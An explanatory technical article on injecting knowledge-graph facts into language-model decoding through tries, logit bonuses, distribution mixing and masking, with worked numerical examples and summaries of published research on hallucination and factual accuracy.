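# Injecting structured knowledge into language models during decoding, and whether it improves factual accuracy

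## Next-token probabilities, knowledge graphs and what counts as accurate

A language model generates text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. It is trained to predict text, not to check it against the world, so it can write fluent sentences that are false. Engineers can try to reduce these errors by changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt (the text supplied by a user or surrounding system), or decoding, the step that turns probabilities into words. Methods that inject structured knowledge during decoding take facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as named links between entities. They use these facts to raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens, or to forbid them, without changing the weights. Whether this makes the text more accurate depends on why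 the model was wrong, what the graph contains, and what counts as accurate.

### How a model generates text

The pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of entries and sometimes more than a hundred thousand. For each position in the text the network computes one raw score per token, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

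P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are positive and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over the next token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the distribution unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

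In an invented example where each city's name is a single token, a model reads "The capital of Australia is" and gives Sydney a probability of 0.50, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.10, and all other tokens together 0.10. Canberra, the correct answer, is in second place. Sydney's logit is higher by ln(0.50/0.30), or about 0.51, so an outside signal that adds more than that to Canberra's logit and nothing to Sydney's would rank Canberra above Sydney.

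A distribution is not yet a word. Decoding is the procedure that gets from one to the other. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it writes "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which gives Sydney half the time and Canberra three times in ten. (A setting called temperature, which divides all the logits by a constant before softmax, makes the draw more or less adventurous.)

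Beam search keeps B unfinished texts at a time, extends each one, and retains the B best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual score, the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens so far, often divided by a power of the text's length so that long texts are not penalized for their length. Beam search can keep a good sequence that greedy decoding would discard at the first token, a weakness that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats as greedy decoding's main drawback. If, to use invented numbers again, the best next token after "Sydney" has probability 0.3 and the best one after "Canberra" has 0.8, a beam of two keeps both cities, and the Canberra text ends up with the higher probability, 0.24 against 0.15.

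That would be luck, however, because beam search finds more probable text, and probability here measures how typical a sentence is of the language, not whether it is correct. Aboulalaâ writes that "no term in its objective refers to the world".

### Triples, paths and tries

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The graph for the invented example contains two triples, (Australia, capital, Canberra) and (Australia, largest city, Sydney). A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts where the last one ended. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a path that answers a question about the historian Niall Ferguson's wife. It goes from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali.

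A trie, or prefix tree, stores sequences so that those with the same beginning share it. With the two Australian facts written as tokens, it looks like this:

```
Australia ──┬── capital ── Canberra
            └── largest ── city ── Sydney
```

After "Australia", the trie allows "capital" or "largest" to come next. After "Australia capital", it allows only "Canberra". Looking up a prefix this way supplies a knowledge signal, which is a score or a permission for each candidate token. A decoder can use the signal to shift probabilities while keeping every token possible (soft reweighting), or to set the probability of every token the trie doesn't allow to zero (masking).

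Sydney and Canberra are both in the graph, so a method that favoured any entity linked to Australia would make both more likely and could easily leave Sydney ahead. The signal helps only if it identifies the right relation as well as the right country.

### Why models produce false statements

Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination. Some occur because the model never learned the fact in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to memorise each one. For such facts, the paper derives a lower bound on the error rate after the first phase of training. The rate should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in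 the training data, so if a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. The bound does not cover models that have had further training or that decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage declining, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

Australia's capital is not a rare fact, and the example model has evidently learned it, since it gives Canberra a probability of 0.30, but a wrong answer outweighs it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, describe a real case in which a model outputs Seattle as the capital of Washington state while Olympia keeps a high probability. They tested Llama 3 8B, an open model, on questions drawn from the DBpedia knowledge base. The correct answer was the model's most probable token 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9%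 of the time. The 57.9% is probably too high, since any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer counted as a match. Their other experiment provides stronger evidence. When they blocked the tokens that spell "unsure", the accuracy of the larger Llama 3 70B on DBpedia's most popular entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Llama 2 70B, an older model of the same size, gained only about two points.

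*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) more carefully distinguishes failures of storage from failures of recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that point. It counts a fact as recalled only if the model usually gets all four of a set of differently worded questions right, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. Wikipedia is about the best case for storage, and models would surely do worse on private or very recent facts. Still, on public facts, strong models seem to fail more often because they can't recall a fact than because they haven't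 stored it. That is encouraging for a method that only has to make a stored answer more likely, though reasoning is an alternative to using a graph for this.

Sometimes the correct token is far less likely than its rivals. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of what models store but do not express, used a scorer that reads a model's internal state. For 9% of all questions, the scorer ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. In such cases a small boost to the correct token would do little, so it needs a large boost or a mask that removes its rivals.

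Misleading context can also make a model answer wrongly when it would otherwise be right. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on 86 questions in health, economics and psychology that each model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The prompt included a fabricated document, written like an encyclopedia article, that supported a wrong option. Pooled across the five models, most responses followed the document. Across this test and two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Claude and GPT models kept their original answers more often than the other three.

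### Why act on the distribution

Changing a model's weights is the obvious way to add a fact it did not learn in training, but retraining is expensive, and facts change. That expense motivated *Knowledge Infused Decoding* (2022), one of the first methods to steer an existing model with a trie of retrieved facts. Further training can also increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on new information at first lowered a model's hallucination rate and later raised it.

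Putting the facts in the prompt is easy and, for most purposes, the natural thing to try. But the model's weights then determine how much the supplied text affects the answer, and the model can rely on that text too little or too much. *HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical test, measures the first error as the share of wrong answers that stay wrong after the model receives correct evidence, and the second as the share of right answers that turn wrong after it receives incorrect evidence.

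When the graph acts directly on the next-token distribution, whoever builds the decoder, rather than the model's weights, determines how far the graph can override the model. The builder can even guarantee that certain tokens never appear. This control does not show that the output will be more accurate, because a false triple changes the probabilities as much as a true one. The method also needs access to the logits, or some way to alter them, which many commercial models do not offer.

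### Early models that copied from a graph

The idea is older than today's large models. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *A Neural Knowledge Language Model*, built a network that predicted whether the next word depended on a fact and, if so, copied the word from the description of that fact. Logan and colleagues (2019), in *Barack's Wife Hillary*, used a graph that grew with the text, and their model decided at each step whether to mention an entity. To mention one related to an earlier entity, it chose the earlier entity, then a relation, and could copy the name of the entity that relation led to. Trained on only 600 documents, it completed factual sentences with the right first word 29.3% of the time, against 15.3% for the small version of GPT-2, which was trained on over eight million. For capitals, however, its first choice was never right, and it continued "The capital of India is"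 with "a". Logan and colleagues attribute its weakness on common relations to choosing the wrong relation, not to gaps in the graph.

Those models had to learn to copy during training, while a separate line of work restricted what the decoder could output. *An end-to-end Generative Retrieval Method for Sponsored Search Engine* (2019) used a trie inside beam search so that a model could output only keywords that advertisers had bid on. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) did the same with the titles of about six million Wikipedia articles, in a system that names the entity a passage refers to. Its average F1 score (defined below) was 88.8 with the restrictions and 79.6 without. Producing a valid title is much easier than producing a true sentence, but later systems applied almost the same mechanism to facts.

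### Accurate, or only faithful to the graph

Factual accuracy means that what the model writes is true, judged against reference answers or checked claims. Faithfulness to the graph means that what it writes can be found in the graph. An output can meet either standard and fail the other, because a graph may contain errors and omit true facts.

When Logan and colleagues changed Barack Obama's birth date in their graph from 4 August 1961 to 21 March 2013, the model's top three predictions changed to "March", "21" and "2013", which matched the graph but were wrong. Luo and colleagues found the reverse in their graph-constrained experiments, a correct answer with a wrong path. Without the graph restriction, their model correctly answered that the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from Mobile, Alabama, but the path it wrote to justify the answer gave his birthplace as Tampa. On Complex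 WebQuestions, a benchmark of multi-step questions, removing the restriction barely changed the share of questions answered correctly, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph. Even a path that exists in the graph may be weak evidence. The Ferguson path reaches the right name by assuming that two people are married because they have a child together.

Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguishes intrinsic unfaithful text, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic unfaithful text, which adds something the source cannot confirm. Given the two Australian triples, "The capital is Sydney" contradicts the graph, while "Canberra lies inland" is true but absent from it. A strict test of faithfulness would penalise both.

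Four measures of accuracy recur in the research, and each is blind to something:

- Hit is the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears in the model's output. "Sydney or Canberra" counts as a hit.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the given answers are correct) and recall (how many of the correct answers were given). "Sydney or Canberra" has precision 0.5 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.67.
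- ROUGE-L compares a text with a reference by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" matches the true sentence on five words out of six and scores 0.83.
- Atomic-fact precision splits a text into short statements of one fact each and reports the share that a chosen reference source supports.

The last of these comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. It suits longer text, where a single verdict of right or wrong is too crude. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), for example, a small model answers the question about Australia's capital correctly in one sentence. A retrained version gives the same answer, then adds that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast, has over three million people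 and is home to the parliament building. Only two of its five claims are true, the ones about the capital and the parliament building, so its precision is 0.4. A test that looked only for the word "Canberra" would mark both answers correct.

The measure is limited by its assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates: people would agree on whether the source supports a statement, every statement matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues note that it also ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less or declining hard questions. ChatGPT scored 58.3% on their biography-writing task after declining about one request in seven, while the older InstructGPT, which almost never declined, scored 42.5%.

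## Building a trie of facts and looking it up during generation

A decoder can consult a knowledge graph before every token only if the relevant facts are already in a form it can search quickly. Preparing the facts means finding the entities in the question, retrieving passages or part of a graph about them, collecting triples, turning the triples into token sequences, and storing the sequences in a trie. The decoder then queries the trie before the model generates each token. A mistake in an early step can easily reach the output, because no later step checks the facts again.

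### Starting from text

*Knowledge Infused Decoding* builds its trie from 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages. A retriever converts the question and each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, then picks the passages whose vectors best match the question's. On ELI5, a set of everyday questions that need answers of a paragraph or more, retrieving five passages worked best.

The passages are prose, so the system has to extract triples from them. One program replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. An open information extraction program then picks out subjects, relations and objects without a fixed list of relations. In the paper's example, a sentence describes Iceland as a Nordic island country in the North Atlantic and adds that "it is the most sparsely populated country in Europe". This produces two triples, (Iceland, is, Nordic island country) and (Iceland, is, most sparsely populated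 country in Europe). If the first program had taken "it" to mean the ocean, the second triple would be false even though the passage is correct.

Extraction can also reverse a sentence's meaning. The system deletes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and many standard lists include "not". With such a list, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" would produce the same triple as the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

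In the trie, each triple's subject is the key and its object is the value. The system reduces keys to word stems, so "driving" and "drive" share an entry. If an object contains a word that is also a key, the trie links the two, so the object "influence of drugs" links to the entry for "drug". Following one of these links is called a hop.

The system also keeps a local memory, a short list of recently mentioned entities that starts with those in the question. When the model writes a new entity, the system adds it to the list and drops the oldest one if the list is full. It never adds ordinary words such as "the", because no particular fact should follow them. Before each token, the decoder looks up every entity in the memory, follows links up to a set number of hops, and gathers all the objects it reaches. Four hops worked best on ELI5, and longer searches tended to bring in off-topic facts.

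Suppose the trie contains the two Australian triples and the model has reached "The capital of Australia is". The memory holds Australia, and the lookup returns both Canberra and Sydney. The decoder then splits the results into single tokens and raises the probability of all of them. By this point the relation has been lost, so the model has to choose between the two cities without it. Splitting the results also loses word order. "Nordic island country" becomes three separate tokens, and the decoder favours "country" even where "Nordic" should come first.

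The wording of a passage also affects whether a lookup finds a fact. An extraction program would probably turn "Canberra is the capital of Australia" into (Canberra, is, capital of Australia) and file it under Canberra, so a lookup of Australia would miss it.

The method depends on the retriever finding good passages. Its top passage came from the benchmark's reference source only 17.3% of the time on ELI5 and 45.5% of the time on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations. Substituting random passages lowered the ROUGE-L score on ELI5 from 26.3 to 16.5, so the contents of the trie clearly affect the text.

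Searching 21 million passages during generation would be slow, so the system builds the trie beforehand. The trie takes up less than 10 megabytes, compared with 78 gigabytes for the passages and their search index. The published code for *Knowledge Infused Decoding* builds one trie per task, using the questions in the task's training data as search queries. A lookup for a new question may therefore find nothing if no training question covered its subject.

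### Starting from a graph

A ready-made graph already consists of triples, so the system doesn't have to extract them, but it does have to find where in the graph to start. In graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), by Luo and colleagues, one program finds the names in the question, and another, the entity linker, matches each name to an entry in Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph. A breadth-first search then collects every path of up to two hops, where a hop is now one triple. It takes all the triples that start at the question's entity, then all those that start at the entities it reached.

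The system writes each path as a line of text with arrows between the names and a marker at each end. The path for Niall Ferguson's wife becomes "Niall Ferguson → people.person.children → Thomas Ferguson → people.person.parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali", where the dotted names are Freebase's names for its relations. The model's tokenizer splits the line into tokens, and the trie stores the resulting sequence.

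During generation, the decoder looks up the exact tokens the model has written since the opening marker and allows only tokens that continue a stored path. After the closing marker, the model writes its answer freely. The lookup preserves the relation because the relation is part of the path.

An entity-linking error does more damage here than a stray entity does in *Knowledge Infused Decoding*. Suppose someone asks "What is the capital of Georgia?" and means the country. If the linker picks the American state, every path in the trie starts there, so the decoder can generate a path to Atlanta that is faithful to the graph but cannot generate one to Tbilisi.

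The number of paths from an entity is about E^L, where E is the average number of triples per entity and L is the number of hops. If every entity has 50 neighbours, there are 50 paths of one hop, 2,500 of two, 125,000 of three and 6.25 million of four. A trie stores shared beginnings only once, but the saving is limited. If each hop takes ten tokens to write, the 2,500 two-hop paths take 50,000 tokens stored separately and about 25,500 in a trie.

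The tries that Luo and colleagues built grew much more slowly. On WebQSP, a benchmark of fairly simple questions about Freebase facts, the average trie for a question grew from 0.4 megabytes at one hop to 0.5 at two, 2.5 at three and 7.5 at four. One likely reason is that most entities have few neighbours. Their Freebase subgraph has 8.3 million triples and 2.6 million entities, or about 3.2 triples per entity. However, a few hubs, such as countries, have very many neighbours, and questions often mention hubs. The subgraph also covers only the surroundings of entities in the benchmark questions, so these sizes are a poor guide for an open-ended service that has to search a complete graph.

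Building one trie took about 0.28 seconds: 0.12 for tokenizing the paths, 0.10 for assembling the trie, 0.05 for entity linking, and 0.013 for the graph search. A service could build tries for popular entities in advance and cache them, as Luo and colleagues suggest, but it would have to rebuild them when the graph changed.

Accuracy on WebQSP peaked at two hops, and longer paths mostly added noise. In Freebase, though, a single ordinary fact can take both hops, because there is often an unnamed node between two entities. For example, one path in the paper runs from the Australian politician Anna Bligh to a node called "m.0cr320w", which represents one of the offices Bligh held, and from there to Queensland.

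*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the explosion in paths by storing single triples and letting the trie grow as the model writes. At first the trie holds only the triples that involve the question's entity. After the model writes one of them, the system adds every triple that involves either of its two entities. If each entity has 50 neighbours, the trie holds 50 triples at the first step and about 100 at the second, instead of 2,500 paths. Each new triple must connect to an entity already mentioned, so the result is a connected chain of facts.

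This method also puts the whole graph into the prompt, so the graph has to fit. Questions in Complex WebQuestions need up to four hops, and the four-hop neighbourhoods were far too large to use. Li and colleagues therefore ranked the triples by how similar their text was to the question and kept the top 120. For the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark, they had a language model extract the graph from ten supplied passages, which brings back the extraction errors that a ready-made graph avoids.

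They then removed every question whose graph did not contain the answer, because they wanted to test reasoning over a graph. That left 2,617 questions from Complex WebQuestions. Luo and colleagues used a test set of 3,531, so if both groups started from the same set, the graphs for about a quarter of the questions lacked the answer, either because it was lost while the graph was being built or because Freebase never had it. The share was only about 5% on WebQSP. The share of graphs that don't support the answer may be higher on both datasets, since the check only looked for the answer's name somewhere in the graph, not for a relevant path to it.

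### Indexing a whole knowledge base in advance

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) stores about 800 million facts from Wikidata, an open knowledge graph, in one prefix tree that it uses for every question. It has no retriever or entity linker. The prompt instructs the model to write "Fact:" whenever it needs outside information. The decoder then restricts the model to tokens that spell out a fact in the tree until the fact is complete.

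Asked when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model first writes the fact that the director is Danny Boyle. It then continues in ordinary prose, starts another lookup, and writes that Boyle's date of birth is 1956-10-20. In effect, the model does the entity linker's job by writing the entity's name. The tree holds single triples, so its size grows with the number of facts, not the number of paths. However, nothing forces the second fact to begin where the first one ended. If the model wrote another director's name at that point, the tree would supply that person's birth date instead.

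The facts come from a December 2024 Wikidata file that contains only the statements with the highest confidence rank and omits qualifiers, the extra details attached to a statement, such as the dates of a term of office. This omission probably explains part of the system's trouble with questions like "Where was the 16th president of the United States born?", because Wikidata records the number 16 as a qualifier. Pozzi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to reason about order.

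Wikidata identifies entities by codes, which mean nothing to a language model, so the builders replaced each code with a name. They used the title of the entity's English Wikipedia article if it had one. Otherwise, they combined the Wikidata label with a short description, as in "Jane Hajduk (American actress)", because many entities share a label.

Each point in the tree also records how many facts the model can still reach from it. Pozzi and colleagues added these counts after noticing that models tended to generate the same fact repeatedly. Their example concerns the countries that use the euro:

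| Text so far | Possible next tokens | Facts still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Euro, country, | "S" and others | 26 |
| Euro, country, S | "lovak", "loven" | 2 |
| Euro, country, Slovak | "ia" | 1 |

After the model writes the fact about Slovakia, the count after "S" drops to one, leaving only Slovenia. Once it has written both facts, the decoder blocks "S", and the model has to choose from the 24 other facts.

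A tree of this size does not fit in an ordinary computer's memory, so the system keeps it on disk in PostgreSQL, a standard database program. The basic design is a table with one row for each prefix, listing the tokens that can follow and the number of facts reachable through each. An index on the prefixes lets the database find a row in time that grows only logarithmically with the table's size.

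Storing one row per prefix would waste a lot of space, because a fact of L tokens needs L − 1 rows. The builders therefore stop adding rows after a prefix of seven tokens and save everything that follows as a single block, which the decoder loads into memory when it reaches that prefix. With this cut-off, 99% of the blocks are smaller than 116 kilobytes. When only one fact continues a prefix, its remaining tokens go into one row. The builders also had to build the tree in batches, so the same prefix can occur in several rows, which the system merges during lookup.

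The finished index takes 95 gigabytes, or roughly 120 bytes per fact. Doing the lookups in the database may also help, since *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that following a trie node by node is very slow on the specialised chips that run language models.

Because the model writes from left to right, each fact has to begin with information the model already has. The tree can lead from *Slumdog Millionaire* to its director, Danny Boyle, but not from Boyle to the film unless Wikidata also stores the fact in reverse. Pozzi and colleagues added a reversed copy of every fact to a much smaller graph, which had about 10,000 triples about companies from the Bank of Italy. Doing the same for Wikidata would roughly double the index. Counting questions would still be hard, because to say how many films Boyle has directed, the model would have to write out every one and stop at the right point.

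### Names, aliases and split tokens

A person or place can have several names, and a trie usually stores one. Stemming solves only the simplest part of this problem. The demonstration question for *Knowledge Infused Decoding* is whether marijuana impairs driving. Stemming connects "driving" with "drive", but it can't connect "marijuana" with "cannabis", so facts filed under one word can't be found from the other unless some triple mentions both. Stemming can also merge unrelated words. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers".

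In ReFactX, masking sometimes resolves different names for the same relation. When Pozzi and colleagues had a model write a fact about Danny Boyle's birth without the tree, it chose the relation "born" and then a wrong date. No fact in the tree continues Boyle's name with "born", so with the tree the decoder took the most probable allowed token, "date", which led to "date of birth" and the correct answer.

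The same trick is much less reliable for the entity at the start of a fact. The English Wikipedia title for Burma is "Myanmar". A model that begins a fact with "Burma" would probably not hit a dead end, because some of the 800 million facts will be about the Burma Road or the Burma campaign, and the decoder could steer the model into one of those. Large models probably know the usual Wikipedia title of anything famous. This is less likely for obscure people, or for private data with its own naming conventions, and there an entity linker that can match approximate names looks safer.

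Names also split into several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". A method that favours single tokens from retrieved facts, as *Knowledge Infused Decoding* does, then also favours the beginning of "Canada" and the ordinary word "can". It may even favour "berra" before the model has written "Can". A trie that follows exact sequences allows "berra" only after "Can", but it can still commit the model too early. In the euro example, a model that has written "S" must continue to Slovakia or Slovenia, even if it was going to write something else. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidate sequences at once. All the systems that follow exact sequences used it, GCR with ten beams and the other two with three.

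A tokenizer's vocabulary often allows more than one way to split the same string. If it contains "Canberra" as well as "Can" and "berra", the model can write the city's name with one token or two. A trie of tokens stores only the tokenizer's standard split and blocks the other. This is usually harmless, because models are trained on text in its standard split and tend to reproduce it. It matters more when the trie's builder tokenizes a name on its own and the model has to write it in the middle of a sentence. Most tokenizers treat a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the bare word, so the trie may block the token the model was about to write.

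Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, deal with this by building the trie from characters. At each point in the trie, they allow every token whose characters continue a stored string, even if the tokenizer would normally split that string differently. In their example, the stored labels are "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". The token "medical" is allowed at the start because all three labels begin with it, and the tokens "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec" are allowed after it.

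The method must work out which tokens fit at each point in the trie, but checking every token at every point would take far too long, because the tested vocabularies contain between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens. It instead uses the Aho-Corasick string-matching algorithm from 1975, which finds all the matching tokens in a single pass along each path. Preparing a list of 10,000 strings this way takes less than a tenth of a second, and the decoder then only has to look up the stored result.

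A character trie doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but its lists of matching tokens do. ReFactX stores facts as token IDs, so a model with a different vocabulary needs a second index of about the same size. Switching ReFactX to characters would not be simple, because Xu and Bouyarmane put the practical limit of their method at around 100,000 strings, and it holds 8,000 times as many.

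## Adding, mixing and masking: how a knowledge signal changes the model's probabilities

After a lookup, the decoder has to combine a few retrieved tokens with the model's next-token distribution. It can add a bonus to the logits of the retrieved tokens, average the model's distribution with a second one built from the graph, or give every token outside the trie a probability of zero. Any of these methods can put Canberra ahead of Sydney in the invented example, where the model gives Sydney 0.50, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 and all other tokens together 0.10. The methods differ in how much the model's own probabilities still affect the result.

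### The three rules

To add a bonus, let b(v) be the bonus for token v, with b(v) = 0 for every token that the lookup did not return. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding b(v) to a token's logit multiplies its probability by exp(b(v)). Dividing by the new total makes the probabilities add up to one again:

P′(v) = P(v) exp(b(v)) / Σ_u P(u) exp(b(u))

Adding a bonus of 1 to Canberra's logit multiplies its probability of 0.30 by 2.718, which gives 0.815 before renormalizing. The other tokens still total 0.70, so dividing by the new sum of 1.515 gives Canberra 0.54 and Sydney 0.33. Canberra overtakes Sydney once the bonus exceeds 0.51, the original gap between their logits.

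Mixing needs a second distribution K over the same vocabulary, for example one that divides the probability equally among the retrieved tokens. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the share that K contributes:

P′(v) = (1 − α) P(v) + α K(v)

If K puts all its probability on Canberra and α is 0.2, Canberra gets 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.44 and Sydney gets 0.40. Canberra becomes more probable than Sydney once α exceeds one sixth.

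Masking needs only a set A of allowed tokens:

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ_{u in A} P(u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

*Efficient Wide-Beam Generative Retrieval with Model-Native Trie Decoding and Shared-Context Attention* (Jhaveri, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the usual software works. A small program finds the unfinished text's position in the trie, sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, and leaves the scores of the allowed tokens unchanged.

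The table shows each rule twice, once with a signal for Canberra only and once with an equal signal for both cities because both are linked to Australia. Some rows do not add up to exactly one because of rounding.

| Rule | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bonus of 1 for Canberra | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Bonus of 1 for both cities | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
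| Mixing, α = 0.2, K on Canberra | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mixing, α = 0.2, K split equally | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mask allowing Canberra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask allowing both cities | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

When the signal covers both cities, equal bonuses of any size preserve Sydney's 5 to 3 lead. They even raise the chance of sampling Sydney, the wrong answer, from 0.50 to 0.57, because both cities gain probability from the other tokens. Equal mixing narrows the gap but closes it only at α = 1, where the model has no influence and the two cities are equally likely. A signal that ignores relations therefore cannot correct this error.

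Adding and mixing differ most when the model gives the correct token almost no probability. Suppose Canberra had a probability of 0.001 and Sydney 0.80. A bonus of 1 would raise Canberra to less than 0.003, and it would need a bonus of 6.7 to overtake Sydney. Mixing with α = 0.2 would raise Canberra to about 0.20, and α = 0.45 would raise it above Sydney. But mixing cannot remove a false token, because every token keeps at least a share 1 − α of its original probability.

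Another method multiplies the two distributions instead of adding them. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses P(v)^w K(v)^(1−w), rescaled to sum to one, to combine a language model with a much smaller statistical model that estimates which tokens can still lead to a valid output. A token with K(v) = 0 gets probability zero, so multiplying masks those tokens and softly reweights the rest.

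### The smallest change that takes account of the evidence

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) gives a theoretical justification for the bonus rule. It derives the rule by looking for a distribution that stays close to the model's own while avoiding candidates that fit the graph badly. Each candidate has an evidence cost E, which is low if the retrieved triples support it and higher if it uses the wrong relation, or the right relation in the wrong direction. For example, the triple (France, capital, Paris) does not support "Paris has capital France".

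The distance between a new distribution Q and the model's distribution P is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_v Q(v) ln(Q(v)/P(v))

The best Q is the one that minimises the sum of this distance and the average evidence cost, where the number λ sets how much the evidence counts:

KL(Q‖P) + λ Σ_v Q(v) E(v)

There is exactly one solution:

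Q*(v) = P(v) exp(−λE(v)) / Z, where Z = Σ_u P(u) exp(−λE(u))

Rearranging the logarithms shows that the quantity to minimise equals KL(Q‖Q*) − ln Z for every Q. Because ln Z does not depend on Q, this quantity is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens when Q is Q*.

In the running example, suppose Canberra has a penalty of 0, every other token has a penalty of 1, and λ = 1. Leaving the model's distribution unchanged gives a total of 0.70, all from the evidence penalty. Putting all the probability on Canberra removes that penalty but gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.30), or 1.20. The distribution with the lowest total, 0.58, gives Canberra a probability of 0.54. A bonus of 1 for Canberra produced the same distribution, because penalising every other token by 1 changes the differences between logits in the same way.

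Dividing the new probabilities of two candidates a and b cancels Z and leaves a simple formula for their log-odds:

ln(Q*(a)/Q*(b)) = ln(P(a)/P(b)) − λ(E(a) − E(b))

Decoding adds the graph's evidence to the model's preference. For Canberra to overtake Sydney, λ times the difference in their penalties must exceed 0.51. If a signal gives both cities the same penalty, the evidence term is zero and the model's ranking doesn't change.

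The derivation does not fix λ, and a larger value also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the graph. If a false triple gave Sydney as the capital, and so swapped the costs of the two cities, Sydney's probability would be 0.73 instead of 0.33 at λ = 1, and 0.95 at λ = 3. Li and Song prove that changing the evidence shifts the probability of any event by at most tanh(λω/2), where ω is the gap between the largest and smallest change in cost. Here ω is 2, so the limit at λ = 1 is 0.76, and the actual total variation (the largest shift for any event) is 0.40.

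### Masking as an infinite penalty

If only disallowed tokens carry a penalty, raising the penalty gradually turns soft reweighting into masking. With Canberra as the only allowed token, its probability is 0.54 at a penalty of 1, 0.76 at 2, 0.985 at 5 and 0.9999 at 10. Li and Song prove that, as the penalty grows without bound, the result approaches the model's own distribution restricted to the allowed candidates and rescaled. The model's relative preferences among allowed candidates therefore stay the same, which is why a mask that allows both Canberra and Sydney leaves Sydney ahead.

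How large a penalty must be to work like a mask depends on the model. If the model had given Canberra a probability of 0.001, a penalty of 5 on everything else would raise it only to 0.13. A finite penalty always leaves the other candidates possible. This matters because Li and Song also prove that no hard rule based on an incomplete graph can reject every false claim the graph doesn't support and still keep every true one.

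A penalty or a mask cannot restore a candidate whose probability is already zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but many decoders discard all but the most probable tokens, often the top 50, before sampling. If the decoder does this before applying the graph's bonus, the bonus cannot recover a correct token ranked 60th, although mixing still could.

### Masking one token at a time

Li and Song prove their results for complete chains of reasoning, each with one probability and one cost. A decoder masks one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

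Take again a trie that stores Burma under "Myanmar" and also contains facts about the Burma Road. Asked about the country, a model starts its fact with "Burma" with probability 0.6 and with "Myanmar" with probability 0.4. After "Burma", the only continuation in the trie is "Road", which the model gives 0.01. After "Myanmar", the only continuation in the trie has probability 0.9. (The numbers are invented.)

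| | Burma Road | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of the sequence | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Share among valid sequences | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Share under step-by-step masked sampling | 60% | 40% |

The middle row shows the model's probabilities conditioned on valid sequences, as if the model wrote freely and we discarded every output that was not in the trie. The mask gives a different result. It does nothing at the model's first choice because both starts are valid. After "Burma", it removes 99% of the model's probability and leaves "Road" as the only option, and the model cannot go back and choose "Myanmar".

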